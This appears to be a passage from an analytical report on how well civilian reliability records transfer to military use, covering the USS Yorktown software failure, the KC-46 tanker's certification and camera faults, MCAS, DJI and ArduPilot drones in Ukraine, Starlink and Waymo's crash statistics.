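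Rushton said that the Navy had deliberately postponed adding the data-field checks found in finished systems until the wiring was complete. CAE normally took about three years on such a project but had finished this one in eight months. One of its managers said that the ship went to sea without the usual formal testing and software certification. The Yorktown had already lost propulsion twice to overflows during Rushton's command, though the crew had quickly restored it.

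Military testing did not catch the problem either. In March 1997 the Navy's operational test force examined the system, noted no major deficiencies and recommended it for other ships. The Yorktown also completed a five-month voyage that included counter-narcotics work in the Caribbean. Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997) reported that the Navy judged the project a success. Those trials gave useful evidence that a smaller crew could run the ship, but weak evidence about what would happen if someone entered an invalid number. Two days before the September failure, an assessment report stated that the ship met all its mission requirements. The final report, which the fleet's commander approved in October, did not mention the failure.

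The Navy went ahead with plans for the other cruisers and in May 1998 awarded Litton, another company, a contract worth about $138 million. It then had difficulty fitting the new system to old machinery. Walsh reports in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* that the first installation took 70 weeks instead of nine, with repeated software faults and hardware failures. The Navy eventually cut back the programme and kept the ships' old copper data cables in place of at least one planned fibre-optic network.

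### Why the chips' record transferred better

Most of the chip failures that worried the military had physical causes, such as heat, moisture and vibration, which affect chips the same way in a car and a missile. Engineers can measure those stresses in both places and test the difference. Software does not wear out, and how often it fails depends on how it is used (its operational profile). Years of NT use in offices could therefore provide very little evidence about what a zero in a fuel-valve database would do.

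The chip was also much the same in commercial and military use. A contractor could buy one from the production line that supplied a car maker and test it separately from the weapon. The Yorktown combined commercial computers and a commercial operating system with naval control software and old engines for the first time, so even if each part had a good record, the connections between them would have been untested.

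Large numbers also help less with software than with chips. Most random defects in chips affect only a few of them, although a bad batch can affect many. Copies of a program share every design fault, so the Yorktown's 27 terminals offered little protection against the bad entry, which brought them all down.

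## Airliners converted into military tankers

Unlike the Yorktown's control software, an airliner cannot go into service until a regulator has approved its design. When the US Air Force buys a converted airliner, it inherits much of that approval. This is the most formal way that civilian assurance carries over into military use.

Boeing builds the KC-46A Pegasus, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, from its 767 airliner. Navy aircraft take fuel from a trailing hose, but Air Force aircraft take it through a boom, a rigid telescoping pipe that an operator on the tanker steers into a receptacle on the receiving aircraft. Boeing won the contract in February 2011, and the Air Force accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019.

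### Who certifies what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It can amend the certificate when the maker changes the design, and it can issue a supplemental type certificate for further modifications, such as added equipment. The KC-46 gained its approvals in layers:

1. Boeing started from the 767-200ER, an airliner that the FAA had already certified.
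2. It turned this into a freighter, the 767-2C, with provisions for tanker equipment. The FAA granted an amended type certificate for the freighter in December 2017. Boeing (2017) listed the avionics, automatic flight controls, environmental control system and new fuel system among the things it had tested.
3. The FAA then granted a supplemental type certificate for the equipment that makes the freighter a tanker. Military Embedded Systems' *FAA certification is complete for the Boeing-built KC-46 aircraft* says that it covers the refuelling systems and mission avionics.
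4. The Air Force issues a military type certificate for functions and equipment that the FAA cannot certify.
5. The tanker flies under a military airworthiness certificate, which the Air Force bases on the FAA-approved design.

According to a U.S. Air Force airworthiness document, the service accepts FAA certification on the condition that its own planned "configuration, usage, and operating environment" are consistent with that certification. This condition is much more precise than the general preference for commercial products, which requires only that an item be suitable. If an official had applied the same three tests to Agent Orange, the difference in usage alone would have been enough to reject the comparison with American roadsides.

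Civil rules also apply after delivery. Air Mobility Command's *KC-46 Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2025) requires maintainers to keep the aircraft consistent with its FAA-approved design throughout its life, fit only parts from the approved catalogue and base every major repair on FAA-approved data.

Civil certification mainly establishes that an aircraft can fly safely and that the equipment on board does not endanger it. The military has to find out whether a tanker can refuel a stealth fighter at dusk or survive an attack. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, describes trials in Guam's humidity, Alaska's cold and Arizona's heat, as well as tests of missile defences and of curtains to protect the crew from a nuclear flash. The Air Force also has to clear each type of receiving aircraft separately.

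The boundary therefore lies between functions, and one piece of equipment can fall on both sides of it. The test team showed in flight that the KC-46's boom met the FAA's criteria, but the boom and the cameras used to guide it have caused the tanker's worst problems. Equipment can be safe to carry and still do its military job badly, and the same is true of weapons.

### The camera system

The boom operator on older tankers looks out of a window, but on the KC-46 the operator sits in the main cabin and steers the boom using a digital image that the Remote Vision System (RVS) builds from cameras and sensors. Airline crews have no comparable task, so decades of 767 flights were no evidence that the system would work.

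By 2016 the Air Force knew that the KC-46's remote vision system had major faults. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46’s New Remote Vision System Completes Initial ‘Non-Contact’ Testing* reports that operators suffered eye strain and headaches, and in some light struggled to see the receptacle. An operator who misses the receptacle can scrape the boom along the other aircraft. On a stealth aircraft, the damage can make the plane visible to radar, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026).

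The Pentagon ranks such faults by severity. Category 1 is the most serious, and GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) describes these critical deficiencies as shortfalls that can cause death, injury, or aircraft loss or damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Update* describes Category 2 faults as those that "impede or constrain successful mission accomplishment". Two of the KC-46's Category 1 faults are in the camera system.

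Trimble reports in *KC-46 Recovery Plan Moves Vision System Upgrade To 2028* (2026) that the Air Force refused to accept the original vision system in 2017, which delayed deliveries by two years. It then accepted the first aircraft with the fault unresolved. In April 2020 Boeing agreed to replace the entire system with RVS 2.0 at no extra cost to the government.

Accounts differ on whether RVS 2.0 was originally due in 2023 or March 2024. Defense One (2025) reports that delivery then slipped to October 2025, then 2026, then mid-2027. Civil certification caused part of the delay. RVS 2.0 uses commercial off-the-shelf cameras, and The Aviationist's *Air Force And Boeing Launch KC-46 Recovery Plan After Years Of Readiness* (2026) attributes the delay partly to certifying them, along with technical problems and design reviews. Breaking Defense (2025) also mentions the FAA's certification process.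 Commercial cameras still need approval before they can be installed in a certified aircraft, so the approval process can slow the repair of a military fault.

In January 2022 GAO recommended that the Air Force assess how mature the new technology was, write a plan for developing it and test a prototype in an operational environment, all before or soon after approving the redesign. The Air Force did not agree to any of these steps. The later delays suggest that GAO's advice was sound, although a prototype trial would not have shortened the certification of the cameras.

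RVS 2.0 first flew in November 2025. In June 2026, Boeing (2026) announced that it had completed the first phase of flight tests, which validated the cameras and processing hardware but did not involve connecting the boom to another aircraft. Under a recovery plan announced in May 2026, the Air Force will start fitting the system in early 2028 and finish the existing fleet in seven years instead of 13, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Boeing accelerate KC-46 upgrades to target readiness*. Even on that schedule, some tankers could still have the old cameras in the mid-2030s.

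DOT&E has reported that crews are not allowed to refuel in light that requires the long-wave infrared sensor until they get the new system. Air Mobility Command, which runs the tanker fleet, has approved the KC-46 for deployment with limitations. But DOT&E told the Air Force in May 2020 that it would not submit its report on the initial operational tests, which began in May 2019, until it had results from a camera system representative of the production version. The tanker has therefore been in service for years without the independent evaluation that operational testing is supposed to provide.

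The contract set a firm price, which left Boeing to bear much of the cost. By January 2026 the company had lost more than $8 billion on the programme, according to Trevithick, *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the Air Force ordered the last 15 aircraft under the original contract, for just over $2.81 billion. Boeing had delivered 116 of the planned 188 by then. The Air Force wants 75 more but says it will not finalise that deal until Boeing has finished developing the new cameras and resolved other problems. This gives the Air Force more leverage than most buyers of commercial technology have, but neither Boeing's losses nor the prospect of another order has led to a quick repair.

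### Do the faults cluster in the military parts?

The KC-46 tanker's most serious defects are in equipment that an airliner doesn't have. In February 2026 the Air Force had three critical deficiencies left to fix, two in the camera system and one in the boom. The boom is too stiff, so an aircraft with little spare thrust, such as the A-10 attack jet, cannot push hard enough to keep it in place. A more powerful aircraft can overcome the stiffness, but its pilot must then reduce power. Defence Blog's *Boeing KC-46 boom falls into Atlantic in second snap-off in a year* describes an accident in which a student pilot in an F-22 fighter did not reduce power enough, so the fighter kept moving relative to the tanker while the two were still connected.

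The civil-derived parts include several counterexamples, however. One of the seven Category 1 deficiencies that GAO counted in January 2022 was in the flight management system, the computer that helps the crew plan and follow a route. GE Aviation made the system, and Carey notes in *FAA's OK Of Baseline KC-46 Marks Avionics First* that the FAA's amended type certificate covered it. By August 2023 GE had developed a software fix that seemed to work, but the Air Force was still monitoring the fix before closing the deficiency. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New KC-46 Remote Vision System Slips Another 18 Months, to Summer 2027* listed the environmental control system, which Boeing had also tested for the amended certificate, among the major problems.

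Like the cameras, the flight management system lacked a long record of reliability in civilian use. It had a civil certificate, but it was first approved on the 767-2C. A part's newness may therefore matter more than its military purpose. The Air Force's older KC-135 tankers have refuelled aircraft for more than 60 years, so military booms are not inherently unworkable.

Parts with a record of civilian use have also worn out early, so newness does not explain all the failures. GAO reports unexpected failures of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are not running. Officials blamed assumptions carried over from the civilian aircraft. Military use is heavier and shortens the life of critical parts, but the Air Force had not planned for enough replacements, and maintainers have had to take parts from other tankers. The unit may have been good enough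 for an airline, but the Air Force did not adjust its estimate of the unit's lifespan for military use.

The maintenance manuals also reflect civilian assumptions, because Boeing wrote them for people repairing a civil 767-2C rather than for the way military technicians usually work. Even when carrying cargo, the job closest to a civil freighter's, crews had to reject some standard military pallets because of the KC-46's limits on weight distribution. Units have also reported cracks in the airframe, but they did so alongside complaints about Boeing's quality control, so the cracks may have more to do with how Boeing built particular aircraft than with the design the FAA approved.

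These problems have made the KC-46 less dependable than the much older KC-135. In fiscal year 2024 the KC-46 was capable of at least one of its missions 62 per cent of the time, against a requirement of 90 per cent. The figure for the KC-135, which entered service in 1957, was just under 68 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. The Air Force says the refuelling equipment, including shortages of parts for it, is the main reason KC-46s are unavailable. The military equipment therefore remains the larger problem by this measure too, but civil certification does not guarantee that the rest of the aircraft will be ready when needed.

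### MCAS on the tanker and the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software that pushes an aircraft's nose down when it detects that the nose is too high. It relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS became notorious after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading led the software to force the nose down repeatedly.

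MCAS had first appeared on military aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing’s 767 Tankers Also Use Augmented Pitch System* (2019) reports that Boeing considered a similar system for the commercial 767 in the 1980s but found that small fins gave adequate control. By 2011, Boeing had delivered tankers with the first version of MCAS to Italy and Japan. The KC-46 tanker needs such a system because its balance shifts as it moves and offloads fuel. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, six months after winning the KC-46 contract.

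The two versions differed in ways that mattered in the crashes. The comparison below draws on Aviation Week, the Air Force's statement to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and reports by Quartz and aeroTELEGRAPH.

| | KC-46 | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Two angle-of-attack readings, which the system compares | One angle-of-attack reading |
| When the pilot pulls back on the controls | MCAS disengages | MCAS stays active |
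| After it has acted | Does not push the nose down repeatedly | Resets and can push the nose down again |

With one sensor, the software could not distinguish a broken vane from a nose that really was too high. Comparing two sensors can reveal that something is wrong, though not which reading is false. The override protects the tanker even if both readings are false, because the pilot can take control with the movement that comes naturally when the nose drops.

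Boeing replied that the two systems were not directly comparable. The aircraft differ in size, and the tanker's more advanced flight-control computer makes it easier to compare sensors. These differences are a reasonable objection to copying the KC-46 design unchanged onto the MAX. But CNN (2019) reported that Boeing's planned fix would give the MAX a second sensor input and make MCAS act less often and with less force, much like the military version. At least some of the tanker's protections were therefore possible on the airliner.

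The FAA had certified the 737 MAX with the weaker version of the software, so buyers could not assume that a civil certificate always represented the higher standard. It would also have been wrong to condemn the tanker because its software had the same name. Each version needed its own safety case, based on its own sensors, computers and controls.

After the first crash, Air Force representatives met Boeing to check on the tanker. The Air Force later said that testing had produced no unexpected activations of the KC-46's system. That is modest evidence, since a rare sensor fault might never occur during testing. The second sensor and the override are better grounds for confidence. The Air Force also said that its KC-46 office had no "insight and oversight" of the 737 MAX or the lessons learned from it, although the office was buying from the same company and relying on the same regulator.

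## Consumer drones and their makers' rules in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have flown consumer drones whose makers never agreed to supply either army. The company that sold the US Air Force its tankers, by contrast, wanted the work and had to pay for many of the repairs. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, opposes any use of its camera drones in combat. The volunteers who write ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, have a rule against weapons. Both products were used at the front anyway, and each maker's ability to respond depended on how much control it kept over its product after releasing it.

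### DJI's restrictions

Soldiers liked DJI's drones for much the same reason holidaymakers did. Hambling (2025), in *Moving Targets*, recalls that the autopilot of an early model, the $629 Phantom, did most of the flying and could hold the aircraft still in wind. That leaves the pilot free to watch the camera.

In April 2022, DJI (2022) stated that it did not market or sell its products for military use, would not service drones it had identified as military, and refused to customise products for armies. Its distributors and resellers had agreed not to supply customers who "clearly plan" military use, and DJI would drop any that broke the agreement. That November, after the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company, DJI (2022) disputed the label and repeated the policy, but conceded that it could not influence how people used its drones "once they leave our control". Dealers could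 lose their supply for breaking the rules, but soldiers who got drones through third parties faced no such penalty.

DJI also built geofencing into its drones to keep them out of areas marked on a digital map, such as airports, prisons and military bases. According to Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*, a DJI drone inside a restricted zone could not take off. One that flew up to the boundary slowed down and hovered, and one that crossed it landed automatically while the pilot could steer only sideways. DJI introduced the system voluntarily in 2013. In 2017, TweakTown reports, the company used geofencing to close most of Iraq and Syria to its drones so that fighters could not use them to deliver explosives.

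DJI offered to block its drones from flying over Ukraine if the government asked, according to the BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine*. The block would have applied to Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones, and DJI warned that it was not "foolproof". The drone's own software applies the restriction, using downloaded map data and a position calculated from satellite signals, so anyone holding the drone can interfere with both. They can skip the update, install a hack, cover the antenna or switch off satellite positioning, according to Hollister's *DJI drones, Ukraine, and Russia*.

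DJI also removed geofencing for civilian users, replacing no-fly zones with warnings in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024 and in the United States a year later. It argued that operators bear the final responsibility. The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it did not require manufacturers to provide geofencing. An army that had counted on geofencing would have been relying on a voluntary feature that DJI could withdraw at any time.

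### A tracking signal that exposed pilots

DJI developed its AeroScope system to help police find drones near places such as runways and stadiums. Every DJI drone sold since 2017 broadcasts its position, altitude, speed, serial number and pilot's location. Hollister reports that a large receiver can pick up the signal from up to 50 kilometres away in ideal conditions, and a portable one from about five kilometres. DJI said that dealers could sell receivers only to legitimate operators, mainly police and security forces. Both Russia and Ukraine had receivers by the time of the invasion.

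The signal that might lead a police officer to a careless hobbyist in peacetime could guide artillery to a drone pilot in Ukraine. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, accused DJI of helping Russia to kill Ukrainians. Hollister found no confirmed case at that point, but later that year a drone expert from the Ukrainian group Aerorozvidka told RFE/RL that "unfortunately, examples exist" of Russian forces using AeroScope to target and kill Ukrainians. A spokesperson for another Ukrainian unit said that Russian forces could find its pilots and start targeting them within five or six minutes, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). These accounts all come from the Ukrainian side, and nobody has published a count of the dead, but they describe the system working as DJI designed it, with soldiers using it instead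 of police.

DJI's answers about the signal were unreliable. The company said that pilots could not turn it off without losing control of the drone, although researchers had revealed a way to do so in 2018. It also told Hollister twice that the signal was encrypted, then admitted that it was not. In 2023, Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI* confirmed that practically anyone could read the pilot's location with fairly simple methods. Vetting AeroScope's buyers carefully would therefore have protected pilots only from people who did not build their own receiver. The Verge reports that DJI discontinued AeroScope in 2023, but that could not stop drones already in use from broadcasting the signal.

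Ukraine wanted DJI to disable products bought in Russia, Syria or Lebanon and to supply a map of those operating in Ukraine. Fedorov did not ask the company to switch off the signal, because Ukraine used AeroScope too. DJI said it had neither the map nor good sales records, since it sold mostly through distributors, who sold to dealers. It had slightly more control over the AeroScope receivers. Fixed stations need a digital certificate that DJI renews each year, and the company admitted it could revoke one early. But this would have worked only on stations connected to DJI's own cloud servers, and an army could keep its stations offline.

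### Altered software and continued supply

In May 2022 programmers released a free tool called CIAJeepDoors, which Ukrainian units loaded from a small black box plugged into the drone's USB port. According to C4ISRNET, the tool left DJI's firmware, the software built into the drone, in place and used a command already present in it to switch off the tracking broadcast. Around June, drones began to arrive with firmware that no longer accepted the command, and a Ukrainian officer said that crews could not hide them without further hacking. Closing the loophole made sense for civilian policing, because criminals could have used the same tool to hide, but at the front it restored a broadcast that endangered the pilot.

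In 2023 a Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", an altered version of the firmware for DJI's Mavic 3. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* reports that 1001 removed the tracking signal, the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and let the drone fly without satellite positioning. By the end of May 2025, the service centres that installed it claimed to have converted 250,000 drones. Outsiders cannot check that number, and at least one analyst has questioned the group's earlier totals, but Shakirov thinks the figures are plausible because they amount to only one or two drones a day for each centre.

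The volunteers wanted to keep their 1001 firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. By never publishing it, they enforced this restriction better than DJI had enforced its own. Only approved centres could install the firmware, from laptops that received updates from the group's server. This central control made the restriction enforceable, but it also meant that an attack on one server could interrupt conversions across the whole network. That happened in July 2025, when unknown attackers broke into the server and disabled the laptops, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

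DJI's main commercial penalty was to stop selling. In March 2022 it told Hollister that it would not leave Russia, but on 26 April it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Gordon (2022) that the company was acting "to help ensure no one uses our drones in combat". Taras Troiak, who had run authorised DJI shops in Ukraine, told the BBC that the shops might run out of drones within months but that smuggling them into Russia from China would be easy.

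Troiak was largely right. An American analyst called DJI drones "ubiquitous" at the front that October, and The Record reports that both armies usually buy them through third parties and then reprogram them. If the 1001 figures are even roughly correct, Russia obtained hundreds of thousands of DJI drones after the suspension. Supplies did tighten for a time. The BBC's *Ukraine fears drone shortages due to China restrictions* (2023) reported signs that fewer Chinese drones and parts were reaching either side, while Ukrainian volunteer groups used donations to restock the army.

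The later restrictions may have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped Mavic sales to Ukraine but still allowed them to Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China cuts drone sales to Ukraine, West but continues supplying Russia*. UNN's *Ukraine has alternative intelligence drones instead of Mavic* reports that a Ukrainian official said Chinese representatives had been monitoring sales in Poland and elsewhere. Both had an interest in making this case. If they were right, a suspension that DJI had presented as neutral gave way to restrictions that favoured Russia.

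### ArduPilot and Operation Spider's Web

ArduPilot is open-source software that anyone may download, use and change. It keeps an aircraft level, holds its height and heading, and flies it between points on a map. The project has no sales or resellers to restrict, so its rules apply to its own developers. The code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted forbids them from knowingly supporting weaponisation, or from designing, testing or using armed systems that run the software. The heaviest penalty is exclusion from the project. The code of conduct also includes a warning that nobody has certified ArduPilot for uses in which it effectively controls human lives.

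The software's users have made no such promise. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, told Hamill (2025) in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* that people may use open-source software for any purpose unless the law forbids it, and that its licences leave such judgements to lawmakers. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, an ArduPilot developer wrote that combatants had used the software in numerous conflicts and that the team could only refuse to support or advertise such projects. Another participant said that it already helped hobbyists drop bags of flour on a target, which requires the same calculation as dropping a bomb. More recently, the project extended its rule to AI coding tools, barring them from generating code that supports weaponisation, although someone with a private copy of the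 code can ignore that too.

The best-known military use came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases in an operation it called Spider's Web. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reconstructs how it worked:

1. Agents smuggled about 150 small attack drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks.
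2. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of the cargo, parked the trucks near the bases. One base was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.
3. The operators opened the cabin roofs remotely and launched 117 drones.
4. They steered the drones from outside Russia through Russian mobile phone networks, watching video from an ordinary webcam on each one.
5. ArduPilot kept each drone stable during the delay between an operator's command and its arrival.

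404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* first reported the role of ArduPilot. Footage released by the security service shows the program in use, according to The Verge's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*. The damage is less certain. Ukraine said it had struck more than 40 aircraft, but Hamill cites an American estimate of about 20 hit and 10 destroyed, and CEPA, another think tank, gives an open-source count of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. Even the lowest figure is remarkable for drones that cost $600 to $1,000 each.

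Two of ArduPilot's creators were astonished by its use in the attack. Chris Anderson wrote that the software had started in his basement 18 years earlier and added, "Crazy." Jason Short wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome," and said he had just wanted to make flying robots. Neither man could have stopped the attack, even if he had wanted to and had known about it in advance.

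ArduPilot's civilian use was unusually relevant to this mission because hobbyists also fly over poor connections, and its developers require automated test flights in simulation before accepting code changes. The planners took advantage of these strengths by launching close to the targets, surprising the defenders and using a phone network that still worked. CSIS concludes that Russia needed electronic defences at its bases and a way to deny attackers the use of mobile networks. With both in place, the same drones and software might have achieved very little. Operators also flew the drones themselves. CSIS thinks image-recognition software probably helped them aim at weak points on the aircraft, but nobody has confirmed that any drone completed its attack without a person in control.

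### Why dependable drones became undependable

At the front, where jamming is routine, the civilian record of consumer drones was a poor guide to how long they would last. RUSI estimated in 2022 that a small quadcopter survived three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone six. If the risk is the same on every flight, a quadcopter has roughly a one in three chance of being lost each time, and fewer than 2 in 100 would complete ten flights. According to Asia Times, RUSI also found that year that Ukraine had lost 90 per cent of its pre-war stock of several thousand drones by the summer.

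RUSI reported in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. According to UAS Vision, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, and RUSI did not say which models it covered. Yuri Shchyhol, a Ukrainian official, gave a much lower figure that August, 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, according to Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). That is about 1,300 a month. The two figures may be compatible, because Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones and RUSI's total may have included attack drones that destroy themselves on impact.

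In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds of RUSI published a slightly different kind of estimate, that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. Pilots steer these drones by live video from the nose. None of these numbers is a failure rate in the civilian sense, because they combine breakdowns and pilot error with losses to jamming and gunfire. The cause of a loss matters less than the total to a commander deciding how many drones to order, but it matters a great deal in judging the product's reliability, since jamming can bring down a drone in perfect working order.

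A consumer drone depends on two radio links. The first comes from navigation satellites. The drone compares the arrival times of several signals to work out where it is, which lets it hold its position in wind and return home. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The second link carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, and an enemy can jam that too. In 2023 Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, most of them mainly for use against drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*.

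Civilian safety features can make the problem worse. A geofenced drone lands when its calculated position falls inside a restricted zone, so a false signal that places it at an airport could bring down a working drone. Jamming also affects every similar drone within range at once, so spare drones of the same model don't provide a backup, just as the Yorktown's extra terminals didn't.

Crews and manufacturers restored much of the drones' usefulness by modifying them quickly. They switched off satellite positioning and flew by camera, as 1001 allows. Aerorozvidka had already built its own eight-rotor bomber, the R18, largely to escape DJI's tracking. Both armies also adopted drones that send commands and video through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian innovation led Ukraine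 to close parts of a supply highway to civilians in July 2025 because of the threat from first-person-view drones. Another response is software that can follow a target after the radio link fails, though CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that people remain critical to decisions about whom to attack.

This way of working needs little assurance in advance. A reconnaissance drone is cheap and carries nobody, so a unit can test a change, lose two drones and have a better version within days. The Australian Army Research Centre calls the ability to design, field and adapt drones rapidly a core determinant of effectiveness in battle. Each change makes the drone's civilian record less relevant, but the unit soon has its own evidence from the conditions in which it uses the drone. The method would be reckless for an airliner,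 and it works less well when a failure means hitting the wrong person rather than losing a drone.

The makers have mostly not helped crews learn how their products perform in war. When someone asked on the ArduPilot forum how well the software withstood jamming in Ukraine (*Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*), someone replied on the project's behalf that it would not discuss military matters. DJI will not service drones it knows are in military use. Both refusals follow from principle, but they leave crews to find and fix many wartime faults without help from the people who know the products best.

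Ukraine is now replacing the civilian Mavic with Ukrainian drones and testing them for war. *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) reports that a new reconnaissance drone from the Ukrainian company Vyriy has an operating range of up to 30 kilometres, about twice that of a Mavic. Ukrinform's *Українські дрони на заміну Mavic пройшли тестування* reports that in November 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed innovation group, tested Mavic-type drones from nine Ukrainian makers against the army's needs and current battlefield conditions. The army plans to order the best ones. These trials were close to an operational test, which the first Mavics never had.

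### Starlink and control after sale

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, has also been essential to Ukraine's army. Its terminals only work with a network that SpaceX operates, so the company can enforce a restriction long after it has sold the equipment. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because the aim was plainly to sink Russian warships. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of the service to control drones. DJI had objected to military use at least as strongly, but it had no comparable way to enforce its objection after a sale.

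Although SpaceX ran the Starlink service, Russian troops still obtained terminals through third parties, much as they had obtained Mavics, and Ukrainian intelligence reported in early 2024 that they were using the terminals at the front. Blocking service in an area would also have cut off the Ukrainian troops fighting there. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a register of approved terminals, and unregistered ones in Ukraine lost their connection. DJI could not have cut off a Mavic this way if it never went online, and ArduPilot's developers do not know who has their code.

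The same difference affects AI developers' contract limits, which are easier to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own servers than when the customer holds the model's files. Hosting also creates a risk for the customer, because an army that relies on a hosted service has to trust the provider's future decisions as well as the product's past performance. Ukraine learned at Sevastopol that those decisions can affect an operation.

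## Driverless-car safety records

Driverless taxis have a far better documented civilian record than consumer drones. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. It must report its crashes to a federal regulator, and it voluntarily publishes the number of miles its cars drive. This gives its cars the strongest civilian record of any machine that moves without a human at the controls.

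### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That works out at about three such fatal or serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. They also had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

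Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, by its driverless miles. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash count for human drivers upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

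| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the size of the reduction relative to human drivers depends largely on the benchmark. The steadiness of Waymo's rate is good evidence that its performance can transfer, at least between American cities.

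The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

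The two analyses use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets its cars use, whereas the IIHS researchers used police reports from the whole urban area. Both find large reductions in injury crashes there, 90 per cent in Waymo's analysis and 76 per cent in the IIHS one. But for all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is only 35 per cent.

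Waymo's researchers have also published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, reductions of 88 and 92 per cent.

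Injuries have fallen partly because the cars are often empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was inside the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in injury rate per crash between automated and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated have also fallen, by 82 per cent, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. These points can both be right, because the cars crash less often and, when they do crash, there are often fewer people to hurt.

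### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow. It leaves out freeways because the company has too few miles on them, and it pools all the software releases the cars have used. The mileage is also too low to draw firm conclusions about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so at that rate even 271.3 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes.

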